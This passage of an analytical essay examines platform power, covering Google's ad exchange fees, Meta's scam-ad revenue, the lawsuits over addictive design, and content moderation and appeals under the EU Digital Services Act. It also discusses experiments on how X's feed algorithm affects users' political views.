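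For more than a decade, Google's ad exchange, AdX, kept 20% of what advertisers paid. Judge Brinkema took Google's ability to charge so much without losing customers as evidence of monopoly power. She rejected a claim that Google had monopolised the tools advertisers use to buy ads, and she did not find its purchases of two advertising firms unlawful. Google replied that publishers have many options and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

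This is the clearest evidence of exploitation in Wertheimer's sense, because the actual price can be compared with a competitive one. If competition would have brought the fee down to 10%, say, publishers and advertisers, who are also users of the platform, together lost ten cents of each dollar to Google's market power. Readers lost only indirectly, as websites had less money for articles, and the ruling did not quantify that loss. The harm also comes from dominance in particular, since publishers would have kept more of the money under competition. The exchanges would still have used data about readers to sell the ads.

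### Meta's revenue from scam ads

Scams need a different analysis, because a person who loses their savings has not gained from the deal. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents from 2021 onwards, that Meta had projected it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods (Horwitz, 2025). According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

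Meta disputes the revenue figure. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected number. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, and the documents gave a selective view of the company's efforts.

Meta's rules for suspected scammers are more informative than the disputed total. According to Horwitz, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose the software gave each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Meta would keep selling ads to all 100, even though about 90 of them would be scammers if the estimates were accurate.

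A high threshold for blocking accounts does protect honest businesses, which matters because platforms can suspend sellers without explanation, as Amazon has done. But Meta was more lenient with some large advertisers than with small ones. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

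Meta made likely scammers who fell below the threshold pay more to win its ad auctions. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. Those results support Meta's account, though the higher prices also made up for some of the lost revenue. Meta's system for matching ads to people's interests tended to show more scams to anyone who had clicked on one.

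In other documents, Meta weighed the cost of stopping fraud against the cost of allowing it. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A November 2024 document put revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. Elsewhere, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the November document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

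A second Reuters investigation, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, examined a stronger effort by Meta to reduce scams and other banned ads. In 2024, a special team cut these ads' share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

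The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that someone who gains unfairly from another person exploits them only if they believe, or at least have good reason to believe, that the gain wrongs that person. These documents indicate that Meta's managers knew some of its revenue came from fraud, even if they overestimated how much. They also planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. That plan is some evidence of good intentions, but it also means they chose a pace that would protect the company's finances.

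Meta's dominance probably explains some of the fraud on its platforms. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, so a business can depend on advertising and still keep out more fraud than Meta did. In 2022, Meta's staff concentrated on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, partly because these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Ordinary victims had less influence, and in 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages.

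But more competition might not solve the problem. A struggling platform needs scammers' money even more than a profitable one does, and many users will not connect a fraud with the company that sold the ad. Making platforms pay for users' losses from scam ads would give firms of any size a reason to refuse them.

### The trials over addictive design

Critics of social media apps object to feeds that never end, videos that start by themselves and notifications that draw people back. Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued over such features. The plaintiffs have focused on design because a federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

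In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman from California, known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal, and Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

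A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about the safety of its apps and the danger to children from sexual predators, so it is less relevant to addictive features. Meta said it would appeal this verdict too.

The California jury heard evidence about one person, so its verdict does not show how many other teenagers the apps have harmed. It matters to the argument about exploitation because jurors held the firms responsible for how they designed the apps. A child who cannot stop scrolling is vulnerable in a way that has little to do with friends or switching costs. The app also uses data from the child's own sessions to learn what will keep that child watching.

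Breaking up Meta would not obviously help. Competition from TikTok led Meta to add Reels, which increased the supply of the endless video that critics object to. A firm that made its app easier to stop using would risk losing its users' time to rivals, unless a law imposed the same limits on them.

### Facebook's data from other websites

Unlike most privacy complaints, a German case against Facebook depended on the firm's size. In February 2019, Germany's competition authority prohibited the company from combining people's Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless users freely agreed. Facebook had been collecting information from any site that carried its "Like" button, even if the visitor never clicked it. People had to accept this or do without Facebook. The authority classed these terms as an exploitative abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Facebook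 replied that it was popular but not dominant, and that it faced strong competition for people's time.

In June 2020, the Federal Court of Justice allowed the order to take effect while Meta's appeal continued. Much as Wertheimer would, the court reasoned that many users wanted to give up less data and that a competitive market could be expected to offer them that choice. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that people can validly consent to a dominant firm's terms, but that the firm must prove they consented freely. The German authority closed the case in October 2024, after Meta gave users ways to keep data from its different services separate.

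In this case, dominance harmed users by leaving them without a choice. Competition might have produced a social network that collected less data, for people who cared enough to look for one, but it would have done less for people who did not know that a button on a shopping site was reporting their visit.

### What people gain from free services

Platforms also give users large benefits, which economic statistics mostly miss because nobody pays for them. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimated these benefits by asking Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a sum of money. The median amounts for giving up each service for a year, in 2017, were as follows.

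| Service | Payment needed to give it up for a year |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 |
| All social media | $322 |

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In another version, some participants really had to give up Facebook to receive the money. The median user wanted about $48 for a month without Facebook in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. Even if the true values are much lower, most users seem to get far more from free services than the few dollars a month that advertisers pay to reach them.

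But the figures cannot show that the terms are fair, just as the hiker's survival does not justify the price of the water. They also measure the value of a whole type of service. Someone might want thousands of dollars to live without search, but very little to use Bing instead of Google. The high figure for search reflects the first amount, but only the second measures what Google adds to what its rivals already offer. The figure for social media also includes the disadvantage of being left out, because people named their price for leaving while everyone else stayed.

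Another way to find out whether people benefit from a service is to take it away and see how they get on. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They compared this group with users who had also been willing to deactivate for the money but were not selected.

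Deactivating for four weeks freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They ended up slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives, by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. But they knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations.

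A later experiment on more than 35,000 people found even smaller gains. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election with people who left for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

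These effects are too small to support the claim that social media makes the typical adult miserable. They are averages, so they could hide serious harm to a few people, and neither experiment studied children. Both took place just before elections, when Facebook may be more unpleasant and more informative than usual. Each participant also left while most of their friends stayed, so the experiments did not test what happens when whole groups of friends leave together.

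It is harder to explain why the median user in the 2018 experiment asked for about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, when people who left were slightly better off. Users may have worried about being left out or less informed. Habit seems to matter too, because several weeks after the payments ended, people who had taken the break were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the comparison group.

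## Who decides what may be posted, and can users appeal?

People who use a platform must also follow its rules about speech, which the owner can change at any time. In the second half of 2025, eight social media platforms restricted posts or accounts in the EU about 120 million times a month on their own initiative. That total comes from figures in Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the transparency reports that platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. Many of these decisions dealt with spam and fake accounts, which few people would defend, but others concerned politics, war, religion or sex, where it matters much more who wrote the rule and who will hear a complaint.

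### From written rules to penalties

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook decides what may be posted. Meta writes one set of Community Standards for the whole world, with separate rules for ads, sales listings and posts that earn money. Software applies the rules first, limiting how fast accounts can post to catch bots and using matching tools to catch copies of material Meta has already removed. For new material, AI models estimate how likely it is to break a rule, then remove it, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or pass it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle users' reports, starting with posts that are spreading fast or could lead to serious harm offline.

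Meta can delete a post, reduce its audience, stop its author from earning money or close the account. The author can ask for another review, which typically takes less than an hour. If Meta sticks to its decision, the author may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created and funds, or to one of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU. Software made 81% of these removals by itself, and almost half of the posts were spam.

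Platforms are using fewer human reviewers. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 within months. Meta plans to use fewer outside contractors and more AI systems built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Its own staff will continue to write the rules. Better software could particularly help speakers of less common languages, since Facebook and Instagram share 2,961 reviewers who speak Spanish but only two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese.

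### How often appeals succeed

Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate varies widely. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated the following EU figures from the platforms' reports for July to December 2025.

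| Platform | Complaints per month | Share at least partly reversed | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,513,000 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,000 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,000 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 12% | 11 hours |

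A high reversal rate can mean that a platform makes many mistakes or that it corrects them readily. People who appeal are also more likely than others to have a good case, so reversal rates are not error rates. X's figure is low because about seven in ten complaints received no decision. Of the complaints X decided, about one in five succeeded.

A user's chances of winning an appeal also depend on the rule involved. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored nearly one post for every complaint about a removal for cybersecurity reasons, but only about one for every nine complaints about a removal for hateful conduct. People who wanted Facebook to take down something it had left up succeeded about one time in ten.

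Some users may never get as far as filing a complaint. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has preliminarily found that the tools Meta gives users to challenge its decisions do not meet the requirements of the Digital Services Act.

### How a small error rate adds up

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. Social Media Today (2026) reported that software made 93.8% of the removals without human review, and that TikTok counted 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct.

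112 million × 0.938 ≈ 105 million automated removals

105 million × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million mistakes

That is almost 14,000 wrongful removals a day. TikTok probably made well over 2.5 million mistaken restrictions in total, because it reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints in the same six months. Complaints also cover videos that TikTok left up but showed to fewer people, which it did more often than it removed videos.

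In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of its removals were mistakes (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). The first figure describes the risk to an ordinary post, while the second is more useful to someone whose post has been removed. A firm can make fewer wrongful removals by setting a higher confidence threshold for its software, but it will then leave up more threats and scams, as Meta did with suspected fraudsters' ads.

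### Platforms as private lawmakers

The legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in *The New Governors* (2018) that the large platforms had built something close to a legal system. Facebook's early moderators worked from a page of examples and their own sense of what was wrong. As the site grew and moderators on different continents had to make consistent decisions, staff wrote detailed rules, trained reviewers to apply them and added appeals. Users had almost no say in the rules. Klonick found that the lawyers who designed these systems drew on American ideas about free speech, and that the firms also moderated to keep users and advertisers happy.

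Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar, argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is a large part of what a platform sells, since a service that removed nothing would soon fill with spam, pornography and abuse. A platform's owner therefore cannot avoid governing speech.

The Commission found that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in early 2025 to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, which gives some support to the comparison with lawmaking. But the figure understates the law's importance, because platforms' terms also forbid fraud and child abuse, and Meta checks even government orders against its own standards before it considers local law. The comparison is weaker for punishment. A platform can ban users but cannot fine or imprison them, and how much a ban hurts depends on the lock-in described earlier.

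In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, describes free speech as involving three parties: governments, speakers, and the firms that run platforms and other internet services. The older picture had only two, a government that might censor and a speaker who might resist. Governments can still punish speakers directly, but threatening a platform is often easier. The platform may then remove more than the law requires, because it risks a penalty if it leaves a post up and loses almost nothing by taking it down. Balkin calls this collateral censorship. He also worries that a platform can silence people without the hearing a court would give them.

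### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while supporters of President Trump were attacking the US Capitol, Facebook removed two of his posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg extended the block indefinitely. Twitter banned Trump permanently on 8 January. Each firm made its own decision without needing approval from a court or other outside body.

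Facebook then referred its decision to the Oversight Board, which received a statement on Trump's behalf and thousands of public comments. In May 2021, the Board upheld the suspension because Trump's posts had praised people engaged in violence. But it objected to the "indeterminate and standardless penalty" of an indefinite suspension, which Facebook's rules did not provide for. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules. Facebook wrote new rules for public figures during unrest, set the suspension at two years and let Trump back in early 2023.

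The review made Facebook give reasons and set an end date, which is more than Twitter's users got. But it happened because Facebook asked for it. The Board normally heard users' appeals about posts, and it did not agree to examine Meta's general approach to disabling accounts until late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Board also could not make Facebook answer its questions, and Facebook declined to answer several, including some about whether the design of its feed had helped spread Trump's claims of a stolen election.

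A federal judge dismissed Trump's lawsuit against Twitter in 2022 because the First Amendment's free speech protections restrain the US government, not private firms. Meta nevertheless paid $25 million to settle Trump's suit against it in January 2025, nine days after he returned to the presidency.

### Meta's new rules in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Meta also loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its software would search mainly for serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta would act on most lesser ones only after somebody reported them.

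Zuckerberg argued that Meta had been censoring too much harmless speech, and Meta says its mistakes in the United States fell over the following months. A study by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The figure does not show how much of the material Meta stopped removing was harmful.

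Meta changed its rules on what may be posted without a public consultation. In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised it for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", with no public sign that it had studied their effect on human rights. The Board can overrule Meta on a particular post, but it can only advise on general rules. Law made some difference in Europe, where Meta kept its fact-checkers for the time being. In the first half of 2025, it reduced the audience of about 9 million Facebook posts there after fact-checkers had rated them.

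### X after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He promised to set up a council with diverse views and to make no major decisions on content or banned accounts before it met, but it never met. In November, Musk asked users in an online poll whether to readmit Donald Trump, and did so when 52% said yes. In December, he dissolved the group of outside organisations that had advised Twitter on safety. That same week, X suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet, under a day-old rule about sharing people's locations. He reversed most of those suspensions after another poll.

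Twitter's previous managers had banned a sitting president without outside review, as Musk's supporters can fairly point out. But those managers were employees who answered to a board and worked from written policies. After the sale, Musk alone could make a rule, apply it to his critics and withdraw it within days.

Users in the EU can now also challenge a platform's decision in court, though few will sue over how they appear in search results. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, sued X after it hid his account from other people's search results. An Amsterdam court ruled in July 2024 that X had broken its contract with him and had failed to explain the restriction as the Digital Services Act requires.

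### Pressure from governments

A government may need only a few phone calls to suppress a message that most people read on four platforms, whereas on thousands of small websites it would have to find and threaten each owner. In 2021, officials in the Biden administration repeatedly pressed Facebook and other platforms to remove posts that discouraged people from getting Covid vaccines. Zuckerberg later wrote to Congress that the pressure had been wrong, though he accepted that the decisions had been Meta's own. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after Trump's attorney general demanded it. Trump had also threatened Zuckerberg with prison before the 2024 election. When a reporter asked whether Meta's new rules were a response to such threats, Trump said they probably were.

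In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade a private firm but may not coerce it into punishing speech they dislike. The case concerned insurers, but the principle also covers platforms, though it is hard for a user to enforce. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five people sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms, and the Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the government had coerced anyone. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts or would do so again. The dissenters thought the ruling gave officials a way to censor people indirectly. Users rarely know what officials said to a platform, so they may never find the evidence the majority required.

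Much government control over content is open and based on local law. Meta restricted over 27 million pieces of content to comply with local law in the second half of 2025, down from over 84 million a year earlier. The drop was mainly due to changes in automated blocking in Indonesia. Large platforms can resist government demands better than small ones because they have lawyers in every major market and publish counts of the demands they receive. But officials can threaten large platforms in many ways, because these companies have a lot to lose, including merger approvals and government contracts.

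### Moderation as editorial judgement

Many defenders of the platforms think that treating moderation as government-like power invites a worse danger, state interference with editorial choices. They argue that a newspaper editor who rejects a letter has not censored its author, but a state that forced the paper to print the letter would be interfering with the press. On this view, a platform that bans slurs and one that allows them are making different editorial choices, and readers can pick the platform they prefer.

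Florida and Texas challenged this view in 2021 by passing laws partly in response to Trump's suspension. Texas prohibited the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and Florida prohibited them from banning political candidates. The industry group NetChoice sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, such as private messages and online payments. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed as expression, and that a state may not alter private speech to achieve its own ideal of public speech.

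Three justices, led by Samuel Alito, agreed with the outcome but thought this part of the opinion was premature and not binding. They doubted that platforms resemble newspapers, whose editors read what they print. Kagan had replied that a platform makes an editorial choice when it excludes some messages, even if it lets most through. She left open how the Constitution applies to a feed based only on what users do online, without regard to the platform's own standards.

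*Moody* gives platforms a strong defence against a state that wants to dictate their rules. This also protects users, because a state that can order a platform to carry speech might next order it to remove speech. The ruling deals less with procedure. The Digital Services Act mostly lets platforms write their own rules but requires them to explain their decisions and hear appeals. An American version would face a legal challenge, since Florida's law also required an explanation for each removal and an appeals court thought that requirement too burdensome. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was too burdensome.

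### The Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

The Oversight Board hears very few cases. Its annual report for 2022 lists nearly 1.3 million appeals and 12 full case decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. Meta conceded that it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted that year. The Board has since added shorter, quicker decisions, but, much like a constitutional court, it still takes too few cases for ordinary users to expect a hearing.

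The Oversight Board influences Meta mainly through its recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them and committed to implementing 80% or "exploring the feasibility" of doing so. That figure is generous because it counts recommendations Meta has agreed only to explore. Some recommendations have made a practical difference. Facebook and Instagram now tell nearly every user when they restrict a post for breaking local law, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Users who know that a government was involved can at least try to contest its demand.

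The EU's out-of-court bodies take many more cases, but their decisions do not bind platforms. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*). It charges platforms a fee for each case and is free for users (RTÉ (2025)). It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, but not X. Its reviewers check whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, but do not change those rules.

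Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided about 10,300, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of the decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
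|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | about 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overturn rates show that internal review leaves many decisions in place that are mistakes by the platform's own standards. When users want a post removed, Facebook itself grants only about a tenth of their complaints, a much smaller share than succeeds in these disputes. The rates do not measure how often platforms are wrong in general, because these users chose to bring a dispute and campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech cases.

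Winning a dispute often changes nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three groups that monitor hate speech, but it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Individuals sometimes have more success. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March.

People who have lost an account are served worst, although they may also have lost their contacts, photographs and income. More than 4,600 eligible disputes concerned suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content. YouTube supplied none at first. It told reporters that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to handle users' data (The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation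 in EU content dispute cases* (2025)), but has since signed a data-sharing agreement. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now negotiating common standards for what platforms should hand over.

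## Can the owner of a feed change what people believe?

A platform can leave a post up and still show it to almost nobody. The author may never find out, and so never appeal. Critics fear that the owner of a feed could use this power to shift public opinion. Most of the best evidence concerns X, which has published part of its code and lets users switch its algorithm off, so researchers can study it without the company's help.

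### How X chooses what to show

X builds its "For you" feed each time a user opens it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced an example post through the code that X published in September 2025. The post is a reply by someone who pays for X's blue checkmark, and X might show it to a person who does not follow that user.

The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from about 35 sources of posts the user might like from accounts they don't follow. It discards duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen. It then looks up more information about each remaining post, such as whether the author has a checkmark and how well the post matches the user's interests.

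Next, a machine-learning model estimates 15 probabilities for each post, including the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The software lowers the example post's score once for being a reply and again for coming from a stranger. By default, it multiplies the score by 0.75 each time, which leaves 56% of the original. Further filters can then remove gore, adult content, spam and violence. Finally, the software mixes the highest-scoring posts with ads, suggested accounts and other items.

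Whoever sets the weights largely decides which posts rank highest. An engineer can reverse the order of two posts by changing one number, without reading either post. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. But in 2023 documentation from Twitter (now X), a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weight, B ranks higher, with 0.85 to A's 0.37.

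A system that rewards replies is likely to favour posts that start arguments. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 American users with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. These answers suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what users think is worth seeing, although people may say in a survey that they want calmer posts than they really enjoy.

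### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether a feed full of angry posts changes people's minds. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, about three-quarters used the algorithmic feed, which is the default. The rest had chosen the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

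This design amounts to two experiments. The first compared people the researchers switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people they switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The differences, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
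|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritising issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, but switching it off had no significant effect. About a quarter of the people who switched it on rejected the investigations into Trump, compared with a fifth of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

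Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the question about Trump runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely moving, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

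Gauthier and colleagues think opinions did not shift back when the algorithm was off because people kept following the accounts they had started following while it was on. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 21% and 27%. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3%.

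People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore does not get the feed they would have had without it.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a default may differ from those who keep it in ways the survey did not measure.

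### Why the Facebook experiments found no effect

Academics working with Meta ran an earlier experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

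A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. It reduced the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% in some users' feeds, compared with 54% for others. The study covered 23,377 people, and none of its eight measures of political attitudes changed.

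These results are compatible with those from X. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm, and removing it had no effect on X either. Nyhan and colleagues left it on and only moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed. Neither experiment switched people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, which would be hard to do on a platform where nearly everyone has used the algorithm for years.

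The experiments also measured different things. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side change slowly, and they did not change on X. Views about a current prosecution or a foreign war are less settled. X is also far more political than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, compared with about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their experiment could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X.

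Meta's involvement is a less convincing reason to dismiss the experiments. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta did not pay them and could not block publication. But *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta had temporary measures in place around the election that may have reduced users' exposure to untrustworthy sources. The researchers may therefore have tested a milder algorithm than usual.

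Both sets of experiments also changed only some people's feeds. If an algorithm rewards anger, politicians and activists may learn to write angrier posts, which then reach people on either kind of feed. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility in the published version of their paper. Comparing the two groups cannot detect an influence that reaches both.

Other experiments have deliberately changed people's political feelings by reordering their feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new ranking systems, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 people in 2024 and reports a statistically significant reduction. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment, on X, in which researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down and changed how people felt about the other party. The owner of a feed could use the same method to increase hostility.

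### Algorithmic bias and Musk's own posts

An algorithm can favour one side without its owner intending it to. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company's researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Duskin and colleagues used automated accounts to study the feed around the 2022 US midterm elections and also found a small shift to the right, though the algorithm made less difference than which accounts each automated account followed.

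Events in February 2023 are better evidence that an owner acted deliberately. On 9 February, Musk wrote that the recommendation algorithm should be fixed the next day. On 12 February, he said engineers had mostly dealt with two problems, one of which had blocked delivery of up to 95% of his posts. A day later, he called fixing the algorithm the company's top priority.

*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts between 13 and 16 February rose far above their level at the start of the month. Views of President Biden's posts showed no such rise. People who saw Musk's posts were no more likely than before to like them, which suggests that Twitter was showing the posts to more people, not that the posts had become more appealing.

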